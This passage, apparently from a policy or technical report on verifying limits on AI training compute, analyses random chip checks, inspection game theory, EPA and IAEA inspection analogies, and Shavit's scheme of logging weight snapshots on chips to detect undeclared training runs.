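The chance that a single visit catches the training can never exceed h, the fraction of time the training runs. If training uses half the chips for 10% of the time, checking five chips per visit gives a 9.7% chance of detection, and checking a hundred would raise it only to 10%. The verifier should therefore check at more moments rather than check more chips per visit.

The opposite mistake is to keep checking the same chip. If the training permanently occupies 5% of the chips, a verifier that checks one randomly chosen chip a thousand times still has only a 5% chance of catching it. The verifier needs to pick a new random chip and a new random time for each check. Remote challenges make this practical because each chip can be checked at its own random times, whereas a physical visit inevitably groups the checks together.

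### Checks that land but find nothing

The figure of 88% for a check that recognises training half the time assumed that checks fail independently of each other. That may be wrong, because a disguise that defeats one check will probably defeat the next. If there is a 50% chance that the operator's disguise always works and a 50% chance that it never works, weekly checks would have a 49% chance of detecting thirty days of training, and even hourly checks could not raise that above 50%.

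One of Kimpson's detectors monitors a GPU's electric current and compares the readings with a reference set of declared workloads. It repeatably failed to detect undeclared training when the reference set itself included training. Its alarms also mean only that the work is unlike what the operator declared, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared work unrelated to AI. A verifier that wants to count only training as a success needs a further test after the alarm.

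Physical inspections can also fail repeatedly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. Replicas can stay in a rack permanently, so they would be as convincing during an unpredictable visit as during a scheduled one. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

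### Notice and deadlines

None of these odds hold if the operator, like the self-erasing malware in the previous section, learns of a check early enough. Let r be the time the operator needs to clear a chip. With at least r of notice, it can pass any live check, meaning one that detects only what the chip is doing at that moment.

An operator can learn that a check is coming when the challenge crosses its own network, or when an inspector applies for a visa or arrives at the gate. Ansari counts periodic and surprise inspections among the methods deployable today. But he also cites a framework by Brundage and co-authors whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, destructive testing and continuous monitoring. They call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

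How much notice a verifier can give before a check depends on how long the operator would need to hide the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking the owners of exported chips to return randomly selected ones at short notice. A few days' notice might be acceptable in that case, since it would be hard to retrieve a smuggled chip from another country in that time. Checks for undeclared training would need much shorter notice, because clearing a chip's memory could take minutes.

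One way to avoid giving the operator notice is to trigger the check inside the chip. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware has a small probability at every clock cycle of freezing the chip and saving a snapshot of the weights. He explains that if snapshots were scheduled, the operator could swap in fake weights just before each one. At his example rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip that trained for 30 days would have a 95% chance of holding at least one. He also considers having a central server order the snapshots, but says this would require stopping the operator from swapping the weights before passing on the signal. Snapshots also leave a record, and if the operator can't alter it, clearing the chip afterwards doesn't remove the evidence.

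When the challenge comes from outside, the verifier needs a response deadline. The deadline must be longer than the slowest honest reply, so that permitted work doesn't cause false alarms, and shorter than r, so that the operator can't clear the chip before answering. If honest replies sometimes take longer than r, no deadline meets both conditions. Fawaz and colleagues kept honest reply times very consistent by timing the computation from the processor's electric current instead of relying on network delays. They estimated that a check would take 903 microseconds.

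A quick reply is useless if a different machine can compute the correct answer and the compromised one can pass it on, which Fawaz and his co-authors call a proxy attack. An operator could similarly keep a few chips idle to answer challenges while the others trained. The challenge therefore has to require work or memory that only the chosen chip could supply in time.

If the verifier excuses missed deadlines on 1% of challenges as ordinary faults, an operator whose chips never failed could leave challenges to its training chips unanswered and use 1% of its chip-time for undeclared training. An inspection for stored evidence after every missed reply would make this riskier for the operator.

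### Drawing times that neither side can predict or steer

A computer can produce memoryless times easily. Paxson gives the standard method, which is to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and wait for

−ln(U) / λ

before the next check. At one check a week, a draw of 0.5 gives a wait of 4.9 days, and a draw of 0.05 gives 21 days. Fawaz and his co-authors state the condition on which everything depends, that the attacker can't predict the random number generator.

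Between governments there is a second condition. If the verifier chooses the times alone, the operator may suspect that it picks moments when sensitive but permitted work is running. If the operator has any influence over the times, the verifier has the opposite worry. Standard cryptographic tools can deal with both, for example as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Before the month starts, the verifier picks a long secret random number v and publishes its hash. The hash doesn't reveal v, but it prevents the verifier from changing v later.
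2. **Public number.** Every minute, a source that neither side controls publishes a fresh random number b.
3. **Draw.** For each chip, the verifier computes a hash of v, b and the chip's serial number, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below 1/10,080, it challenges that chip immediately. There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so each chip gets one challenge a week on average.
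4. **Reveal.** At the end of the month, the verifier publishes v. The operator repeats the calculations and confirms that the verifier challenged the chips that came up, and no others.

The verifier can't steer the draw, because it committed to v before it saw b. The operator can't predict the draw without v. Even if it stole v, it would learn of a challenge only when that minute's number appeared, so a short enough deadline would still work. The scheme also draws separately for every chip and every minute, which avoids the grouping problem. Each challenge should also contain a fresh nonce.

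Challenges may still arrive at different times from those the verifier drew. Tariq and his co-authors point out that a stream of messages can leave its source as a Poisson process and stop being one after waiting in a queue. In a data center, challenges might pile up at a gateway, or inspectors might put off a visit because of a holiday. Paxson recommends testing whether the intervals follow the intended distribution, and names the Anderson-Darling test as a good general choice. A verifier should apply such a test to the times its challenges reached the chips.

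## What inspection games and other inspectorates show

A 35% chance of detection might deter one operator but not another, depending on what each could gain and lose. A verifier that expects compliance may be tempted to check less often. Game theorists have studied this contest since the 1960s, at first for arms control, and regulators of air pollution and nuclear material have dealt with it for decades.

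### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that undeclared training is worth G to the operator if nobody detects it, and that detection leaves the operator worse off by L than if it had complied. With a detection probability of p, a violation is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL

The violation doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + L)

If the loss equals the gain, the verifier needs a 50% chance of detection. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough, and if the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs 90%. These percentages apply to the whole violation, not to each check.

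*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) allows for inspections that miss some violations. If an inspection catches a violation with probability q, the chance of inspecting has to be G/(q(G + L)). An inspection that recognises training half the time must therefore happen twice as often as one that always recognises it. If q is below G/(G + L), the formula gives more than 100%, so the operator would cheat even if it knew the inspection was coming.

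L is the penalty minus anything the operator gets to keep. This matters for AI because a verifier could seize the chips and still not recover every copy of the trained model. If the operator keeps the whole gain G and incurs a penalty P, then L is P − G, and the condition becomes p ≥ G/P. When P is smaller than G, no detection probability will deter the operator.

False alarms also raise the threshold if the verifier punishes them. Suppose that permitted work sets off an alarm with probability α, and that every alarm costs the operator L. Honesty then costs αL on average, and the verifier needs

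p ≥ (G + αL)/(G + L)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 10% to 14.5%. A verifier can avoid most of this increase by investigating alarms before punishing anyone.

### A fixed number of inspections

Dresher analysed a game in which a verifier has m inspections to use over n periods, such as months. The operator may violate in at most one period, and it can count the inspections as they happen. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it. The operator gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 if it never violates. The game is zero-sum, so the verifier loses whatever the operator gains.

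With two months and one inspection, the operator's payoffs depend on what both sides do in the first month:

| | Operator violates | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Verifier doesn't inspect | +1 | 0 |

If the verifier inspects in the first month while the operator waits, it has no inspection left, and the operator can safely violate in the second. If the verifier still has its inspection in the second month, the operator does best to comply.

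Let x be the chance that the verifier inspects in the first month. Violating at once is worth −x + (1 − x), or 1 − 2x, on average. Waiting is worth x. The operator will pick whichever is larger, and the verifier keeps the larger one as small as possible by making them equal:

1 − 2x = x, so x = 1/3

The operator then gets 1/3 on average, the value of the game. Tossing a fair coin would be worse for the verifier, because the operator would wait and get 1/2.

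For any number of months and inspections, with m less than n, the value to the operator is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Two months and one inspection give 1/(1 + 2), as before. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general formula that reduces to this one, and credits Dresher with the original result. The table applies it to a year. For comparison, its last column shows what the operator would get if the verifier decided each month independently, with the same number of inspections on average.

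| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of an inspection in the first month | Value to the operator, fixed number | Value to the operator, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 | 0 |

The values are average payoffs, not chances of escaping detection. But with a fixed number of inspections, they also equal the chance that the verifier runs out with at least one month to go, because the operator loses nothing by complying until the last inspection and violating afterwards. The verifier holds some inspections back to make running out less likely, so with six inspections for twelve months, it inspects in the first month with a probability of 41% rather than 50%.

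If inspections are drawn independently each month, the inspector cannot run out of them. An average of six a year gives a 50% chance of detection every month. That is exactly the deterrence threshold when the gain from violating equals the loss from being caught, so the expected value of violating is zero. The memoryless checks in the previous section have the same advantage.

A heavier penalty widens the gap between a fixed budget and independent draws. If the penalty for detection is nine times the operator's possible gain, the operator's value is 0.52 with a fixed budget of one inspection a year and 0.17 with independent draws averaging one a year. Independent draws reduce the value to zero at an average of 1.2 inspections a year. A fixed budget of three still leaves a value of 0.07, because a month may remain after the last inspection.

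### Why the verifier should commit itself

In a zero-sum game, a caught violation counts as a victory for the verifier, although in reality it also means that the agreement failed to prevent cheating. Maschler took this into account in 1966 and found that the verifier does better if it publicly commits to a random strategy.

With two months and one inspection again, the operator's payoffs stay the same, but the verifier now loses 1 from an unseen violation and 1/2 from a caught one. Without a commitment, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy when the verifier inspects in the first month with probability 1/3 and the operator violates in that month with probability 2/3. The verifier then loses 2/3 on average.

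Now suppose the verifier commits to inspecting in the first month with a probability just above 1/3. The operator does better by waiting, and it violates in the second month only if the inspection has already happened. This occurs about a third of the time, so the verifier's average loss is halved to about 1/3. The operator's average payoff is still about 1/3.

Without the commitment, the verifier has a reason to save its inspection whenever it expects the operator to comply, and the operator knows this. Tsebelis found a related problem when he applied inspection games to crime. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues' summary, he found that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. This result depends on what the inspector stands to gain. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version of the game, where the inspector collects the fine,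 a heavier fine also reduces violations.

The operator has to believe the commitment. Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides whether to inspect, with odds that both sides can verify. The draw described in the previous section, which the operator can verify afterwards, would serve the same purpose for AI chips.

Even with a commitment, an operator facing a fixed number of inspections will violate once the inspections have run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomisation device. If that frequency keeps the detection probability of every possible violation above G/(G + L), the operator can't expect to gain by cheating in any month.

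### A training run is a series of violations

Dresher's operator needs to escape detection in only one month, whereas a large training run may last several months. Von Stengel extends the game to a series of violations with different rewards. His example is a state that steals nuclear material in several steps and gets its largest reward when it has enough for a bomb. If the verifier catches a later theft, the game ends, but the state keeps what it has already gained.

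The verifier's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the operator intends or what they are worth. This helps because the verifier doesn't know what happened in the months it didn't inspect. However, von Stengel also proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

If a model is useful only when complete, and training takes k months, not necessarily in a row, the numerator of his formula changes from C(n − 1, m) to C(n − k, m). With three inspections in a year, the value to the operator falls from 0.55 for one month of training to 0.28 for three months and 0.07 for six. The proportional penalty is unrealistic here, since an operator caught in the first month of training would face no penalty. But a penalty that applied from the first month could only lower these values.

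Memoryless checks give a simpler rule. With λ checks a day on average and D days of training, their detection probability of 1 − e^(−λD) turns the deterrence condition into

λD ≥ ln(1 + G/L)

The left side is the average number of checks during the training. It has to be 0.7 when the gain equals the loss, 2.4 when the gain is ten times the loss, and 4.6 when it is a hundred times the loss. A much larger gain therefore requires only a few more checks, provided that each check detects training and an unfinished model is worthless.

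The second of these conditions is doubtful. Developers save their models regularly during training, and a partly trained one may already be useful. Suppose that each day of training adds g to the operator's gain, and that the operator keeps these gains if the verifier catches it later. It can then expect to train for 1/λ days before a check, gaining g/λ and losing L. Deterring it takes

λ ≥ g/L

If the total gain from 30 days of training is 100 times L, the verifier needs 100 checks in those 30 days instead of 4.6. If the gain equals L, the verifier needs one check instead of 0.7. So whether unfinished models have value matters most when the penalty is small compared with the gain.

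An operator can also change its mind partway through. At an average of one check a week, starting a 30-day run that is useful only at the end isn't worthwhile unless the gain is more than about 72 times the loss. But an operator that has already trained for 25 days only has to avoid a check for five more, so finishing is worthwhile if the gain is slightly larger than the loss. A check that reveals only current activity can't detect the earlier 25 days of training, but stored evidence could reveal them.

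These games also assume that an inspection covers a whole month, but a chip check may cover only a moment. Catching a violation may not end the contest either, because a government might dispute the alarm and continue training while diplomats argue. The games are therefore better for comparing inspection schedules than for predicting how often a state would cheat.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

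*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) examines what happens when the schedule of checks is public. Many air monitors in the United States measure fine particles only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar a year ahead. This schedule is cheaper than daily monitoring. According to EPA data from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year with monitoring every six days and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

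Zou used satellite measurements of airborne particles to see what happened on the other five days. The measurements covered the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

Other comparisons support this reading. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no regulatory standard. Across 490 cases in which a monitor on the six-day schedule was retired, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and closed after it stopped.

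The gap varied a lot with a county's recent pollution. It was more than 7% when pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below it. Counties face penalties for failing the standard, so they had the most reason to act when they were close to failing.

Zou found direct evidence of one method. Local governments issue public warnings on polluted days that ask people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on monitored days than on unmonitored days. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and may find it easy to reschedule work. Coal plants often run around the clock, so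 rescheduling would be expensive for them.

The study is good evidence that a public schedule encourages gaming, even when gaming requires many people to change their behavior. It is weak evidence of how much gaming to expect from an operator of AI chips. A county can't switch off its pollution for a day, so the 1.6% figure partly reflects how hard it was to game the schedule. An operator controls all its own chips and might be able to clear undeclared training from them in minutes.

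For the same reason, a verifier shouldn't rely on Zou's other finding that the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant around sites that measured every third day. He suggests that doubling the frequency may be enough to reduce gaming substantially, although he also found signs of gaming at three-day sites far from any daily monitor. Doubling the frequency looks less promising for chips, because an operator that knows the schedule and loses ten minutes per check would hardly notice the difference between a check every six days and one every three.

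Zou considers random schedules but points out that filter-based monitors need staff to collect samples and laboratories to analyse them. If the EPA drew random dates at the start of the year to let staff prepare, the dates might leak to polluters through local governments. A verifier that relied on the operator's employees to prepare for checks would have the same problem. Remote challenges to chips need no preparation, so the verifier can keep their times secret until it sends them.

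A party that runs its own monitor can also skip measurements. Local officials in Jersey City were suspected of switching off a pollution monitor during a traffic jam in 2013, and Mu, Rubin and Zou found that it took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Zou explained on Resources Radio that when too much data is missing under the US Acid Rain Program, the regulator fills each gap with the highest value from the recent past, so that polluters gain nothing from skipping a measurement. A verifier of AI chips could count missing hours as hours of training at full capacity. This would be harsh on an operator with faulty equipment, but the rule could apply only after the missing hours exceeded an agreed allowance.

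### Nuclear inspections and late detection

In the games above, it doesn't matter when the verifier catches a violation, as long as it's before the end. Avenhaus and Canty developed a different kind of sequential game in *Playing for Time* (2005), which von Stengel cites as a model where the time to detection matters. If late detection is worth less, a regular schedule can have an advantage. For example, if a violation leaves evidence that the operator can't remove, weekly checks at known times will find it within seven days. Memoryless checks that average one a week will take seven days on average, but sometimes much longer.

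Nuclear safeguards follow this logic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to make sure that states don't divert it to weapons. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets targets for how quickly it should detect a diversion, and uses them to decide how often to inspect:

| Material | Time to turn it into metal weapon parts | Detection target |
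|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 edition. They assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they exclude transporting the material and assembling the weapon. A well-prepared state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection might still finish the metal parts before the next one. The 2001 edition allows longer targets where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and the agency now designs a separate approach for each state. FDD (2017), a US think tank, reports that in practice the agency gives more weight to accounting for all the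 material over a longer period, usually a year, than to timeliness.

A verifier of AI training could copy the IAEA's method by asking how long a forbidden run would take to become useful and how long governments would need to respond. If a run takes 90 days and a response takes 30, detection within 60 days might be early enough. But the IAEA can wait a month between inspections because stolen plutonium is still missing when the inspector arrives. Training that stopped before a check may leave nothing to find, so a monthly check of what the chips are doing at that moment would not ensure detection within a month. The IAEA's method carries over only if the chips keep evidence that the operator can't erase.

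Nuclear inspectors also face temporary compliance. The IAEA's 2022 list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility to replace diverted material during an inspection. An operator that loads permitted work onto its chips before a check does something similar, but copying software is much easier than moving plutonium.

The IAEA also accepts that it may miss a violation. Its 2001 glossary lists detection probabilities of 90% as high and 20% as low, for use in planning how much material to sample. Under the deterrence condition, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation only if the loss from detection is at least four times the gain. The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate.

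IAEA inspectors sometimes travel "at a moment's notice", according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022). The agency also conducts short-notice random inspections, although its 2022 glossary treats its ability to do so as varying by state. To support these inspections, operators send information about their activities to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. A fuel factory, for example, might report daily on the material it has received, processed and shipped.

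The mailbox makes a random inspection more useful because the operator has to describe its activities before it knows whether anyone will check them. AI operators could likewise declare each chip's jobs before the verifier randomly selects chips to inspect. An operator then couldn't invent an innocent explanation to fit whatever the inspector found.

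## Inspecting a sample of chips for stored evidence

Shavit designed his 2023 scheme so that evidence of undeclared training would remain after the training ended. Each AI chip stores a small record of its past work, and inspectors later read the records of a random sample of chips.

For example, suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, uses 12,900 of them for undeclared training for 90 days, and does permitted work for the rest of the year. A spot check of a random chip at a random time in the year has a 3.2% chance of landing on the training, so the verifier needs about 72 spot checks for a 90% chance of detection. If the evidence lasts, a randomly chosen chip has a 12.9% chance of holding it at the end of the year, and 17 inspections are enough.

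Stored evidence also allows the verifier to announce the date of an inspection, as long as it keeps the choice of chips secret. An operator that knew the sample in advance would leave those chips out of the run. The verifier can also examine many chips in one visit without wasting effort, because each record covers a period rather than a moment. But it still has to draw the chips from the whole fleet, because records in one data center don't cover training in another.

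### What the chip records

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Training updates every shard at every step. A shard is therefore a product of all the training up to that moment, and Shavit uses it as a fingerprint:

1. At a random moment, so that the operator can't swap in other weights first, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to the host computer, where the operator stores it.
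2. The firmware computes a hash of the shard. It either saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.
3. When inspectors later find the hash, the operator has to produce the shard. It can't substitute another one, because the hash wouldn't match.

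The hashes need little storage. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so at Shavit's example rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, a year of hashes takes little more than a kilobyte.

Freezing a chip could be a larger burden, since the other chips in the run may have to wait for it. A run on 12,900 chips would have a snapshot about every 67 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for a second, the run would lose 1.5% of its time. Permitted training would be slowed in the same way. Shavit therefore recommends the lowest snapshot rate that still leaves evidence on most of the chips in a large run.

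Inspectors can visit the data center, or the operator can send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. The inspectors then confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

### Tying a hash to a training run

An inspector can't tell from a hash what kind of training produced it, so the operator must supply a training transcript for every hash on an inspected chip. The transcript consists of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints of the full model. An operator that trained in secret must either hand over the true transcript, which reveals the run, or forge one.

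To protect trade secrets, the operator at first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The operator later loads the transcript itself onto a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster re-runs a few segments of the training and checks that the result contains the recorded shard. Small hardware differences prevent an exact repeat, so the cluster accepts any result within an agreed distance of the recorded shard.

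Shavit calls a protocol J-efficient and F-hard if checking a transcript takes at most time J, and no method of forging one in less than time F has more than a small chance of passing. F should exceed the time the original training took, because a state might willingly do twice the computation to train a forbidden model undetected. Nobody has proved that any practical protocol meets this standard, and researchers have defeated the original version of the technique this approach builds on. In 2026, Ansari still rated proofs of training as needing research and development.

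Some rules would make forgery harder. If every run has to start from random weights generated from a short seed, the operator can't claim that a shard was a random starting point, or pass off one long run as several short ones. The operator could also commit to its settings and data at the start by having the chip log a hash of them. It would then have to choose any false story before knowing which shards the chip would record. Shavit doesn't see how to extend this to reinforcement learning where the training data is generated during the run.

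A newer protocol, *OVIG* (2026), also makes the provider commit before it knows what the verifier will examine. The task fixes the order of the data in advance. After training, the provider publishes a single hash that covers all its saved checkpoints. The protocol draws the intervals to re-run only after that, so the provider can't alter a checkpoint once it learns that it will be examined. However, this protects a customer who ordered a known training job. To expose an undeclared job, the verifier still needs the hash on the chip.

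### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of inspections from these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | 2.56 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| C | Number of chips the operator has | 1,000 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
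| T_m | Monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Detection probability that the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be found |

The run needs H/a chip-days, so finishing it in T days takes at least H/(aT) chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is therefore at least H/(aTC).

The chip must also hold a snapshot from the run. Snapshots come at memoryless times, so a chip that has trained for one monitoring period holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT_m). In later periods the chance is higher, and the formula ignores this in order to be cautious. One inspection thus succeeds with a probability of at least

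q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT_m))

During the run there are T/T_m monitoring periods with s inspections each. They all fail with probability (1 − q)^(sT/T_m), and the verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m/T

This example uses PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and an operator with 1,000 NVIDIA H100s. H/a is about 29,600 chip-days, equivalent to 81 chips running for a year, or 8.1% of the fleet. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so q is 7.7%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot, the verifier needs ln(0.1)/ln(0.923), or about 29 inspections over the year (2.4 every 30 days).

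This matches the 29 in Shavit's table. The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but the printed figures result from T = 365 days and T_m = 30 days. With T = 30 days, the answer would be about 10.

The size of the run matters far more than anything else the operator might change. The next table applies the formula to 90-day runs. Its last column uses 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the median estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

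| Size of run | Inspections per 30 days, 100,000 chips | Inspections per 30 days, 1.74 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 109 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 62 | 1,090 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 630 | 10,900 |

A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 12,900 H100s for 90 days, while one of 10^24 FLOP occupies only 129, so inspectors must sample many more chips to find the smaller run. Each inspected chip will hold about three hashes from the last 30 days. The operator needs a transcript for each hash, because inspectors can't tell from a shard alone whether it came from a large run or a small one. With 100,000 chips, the operator would have to explain about 18 hashes every 30 days for the larger threshold and 1,900 for the smaller.

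The 6 inspections are a minimum for two reasons. First, if the rule forbids only runs above H, a snapshot from the first H operations isn't incriminating, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H, with T as the length of the second half. To catch every run above 10^26 FLOP, a verifier has to put half that figure into the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 12. Second, Shavit's value for a assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and major developers now widely train with them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Together, the two corrections raise the number to about 25. However, the formula also assumes that training uses every chip at full speed. Less efficient training takes more chip-time and leaves more evidence, so it requires fewer inspections.

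Snapshots could also be less frequent. Taking one per chip every 100 days would raise the number of inspections from the original 6 to about 23, but that might be worthwhile if freezing the chips is expensive.

The formula is for detection within T_m days of the end of the run. By then, the model may already exist and the operator may have copied it. To catch a run earlier, Shavit suggests lowering the threshold to a fraction of H and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. Catching a 10^26 run after a tenth of its training would take about the number of inspections given in the 10^25 row.

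### Inspectors for the whole world

Several companies or countries could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, leaving little evidence in any single fleet. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling all the world's AI chips as if they belonged to one operator. He imagined a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

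The world's stock of AI chips is approaching the size he assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million of them in operation. When a run uses a small share of the chips, the number of inspections depends only on the ratio of the fleet's total capacity to the size of the run, so 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 153,000 inspections a year. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. At that rate, inspecting the fleet would take about 460 inspectors by the end of 2026 for the same 10^25 threshold, or 46 for a threshold of 10^26.

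If the threshold stays fixed, the number of inspections grows as fast as the stock of chips. It grows faster if the verifier wants to catch models of a fixed ability, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train them. Rahman, in a 2026 paper discussed below, uses a threefold yearly improvement in training algorithms. At that rate, if the stock also tripled in a year, the verifier would need nine times as many inspections. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training runs, the number of inspections would fall whenever those runs grew faster than the stock. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than the stock grew in 2025.

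### Longer runs and wider runs

An operator might use fewer chips for longer, hoping that inspectors will miss them. Let b be the share of chips that the original run would use, and suppose that it takes k times as long on 1/k as many chips. If every chip in the run holds a snapshot, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

where s is now the number of inspections during the original run. Each inspection is less likely to succeed, but there are k times as many. For a run on 12.9% of the chips, with s set for 90% detection, stretching it a hundredfold reduces the probability to 88%. Shavit's figure of less than 5% is a relative reduction, and it holds for values of b up to 0.2. Above that range the operator gains more. A run that would have used half the chips could bring the probability down from 90% to 81%.

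Stretching a 90-day training run a hundredfold would make it last about 25 years. In the model used by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, waiting for better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets eventually becomes more effective than continuing an old run. This limits runs to about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and to about two years under an agreement that slowed progress sharply. Stretching a 90-day run to two years would reduce the chance of detection only from 90% to 89%.

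The operator is more likely to be caught if it spreads the same training over more chips for less time, even though many of those chips never take a snapshot. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and trains on 1,000 of them for 30 days. Those 1,000 chips take 3,000 snapshots in total on average, but many fall on the same chips, so only about 950 chips hold at least one. Training on 10,000 chips for three days also produces 3,000 snapshots on average, but they are spread over about 2,600 chips. Inspecting 100 chips would catch the first run with 62% probability and the second with 93%.

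To prove this in general, let β = e^(−fT) be the chance that a chip that trains for T days takes no snapshot. If the operator uses g times as many chips for T/g days each, the number of chips with evidence is proportional to

g(1 − β^(1/g))

The theorem says that this is never smaller for g above 1 than it is at g = 1. Writing x for β^(1/g), the rate at which it changes as g increases is

1 − x + x ln x

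Shavit's printed derivative omits the logarithm, but the theorem still holds. With the logarithm included, the derivative is zero at x = 1, and its slope, ln x, is negative for x between 0 and 1. The derivative is therefore positive throughout that range, so using more chips always leaves more of them with evidence.

With live spot checks, by contrast, moving the training around made no difference.

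### Chips missing from the list

The verifier can only sample chips it knows about. Shavit wants governments to record each chip when it leaves the factory and to track every later sale. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the required level, so production is fairly easy to monitor. Ansari considers such a registry achievable in the near term.

Random inspections also test the list, since an operator that has secretly sold a chip can't produce it. But they can't reveal a chip that was never on the list. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features, and he accepts that the scheme can't detect runs below a certain size because of them. Ownership is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.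 With a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 29% is still nearly 6 million.

The scheme can still work if the list of chips is incomplete. If half of the 12,900 chips in the earlier example were unregistered, the verifier would need about 12 inspections every 30 days instead of 6. Detection fails completely only if the operator can do the whole run on unregistered chips.

### Logs that an operator can attack

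The operator has the chips in its own building, and Shavit assumes that it can defeat their firmware protections. He relies on inspectors finding the physical damage, since most hardware attacks require opening or altering the chip. Such damage would be easier to find if the packaging were tamper-evident. An operator that disabled the logs on all its training chips would then be about as likely to be caught as one that left them alone.

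The reply is weaker for attacks that leave no marks. Someone might extract a chip's signing key by measuring its power use, then forge the log. A chipmaker might also help its own government by signing firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. If such a method works on one chip, it probably works on all of them, and more inspections won't help. Shavit recommends open designs for the security hardware so that suspicious governments can examine them, but leaves supply-chain attacks as an unsolved problem.

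Current chips also lack the sealed logs that the scheme needs. Scher and Thiergart discuss putting a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, where it could save snapshots of the chip's memory. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then be fitted to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes collecting evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which avoids the need for a log on the chip, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

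### Recognising the snapshot as training

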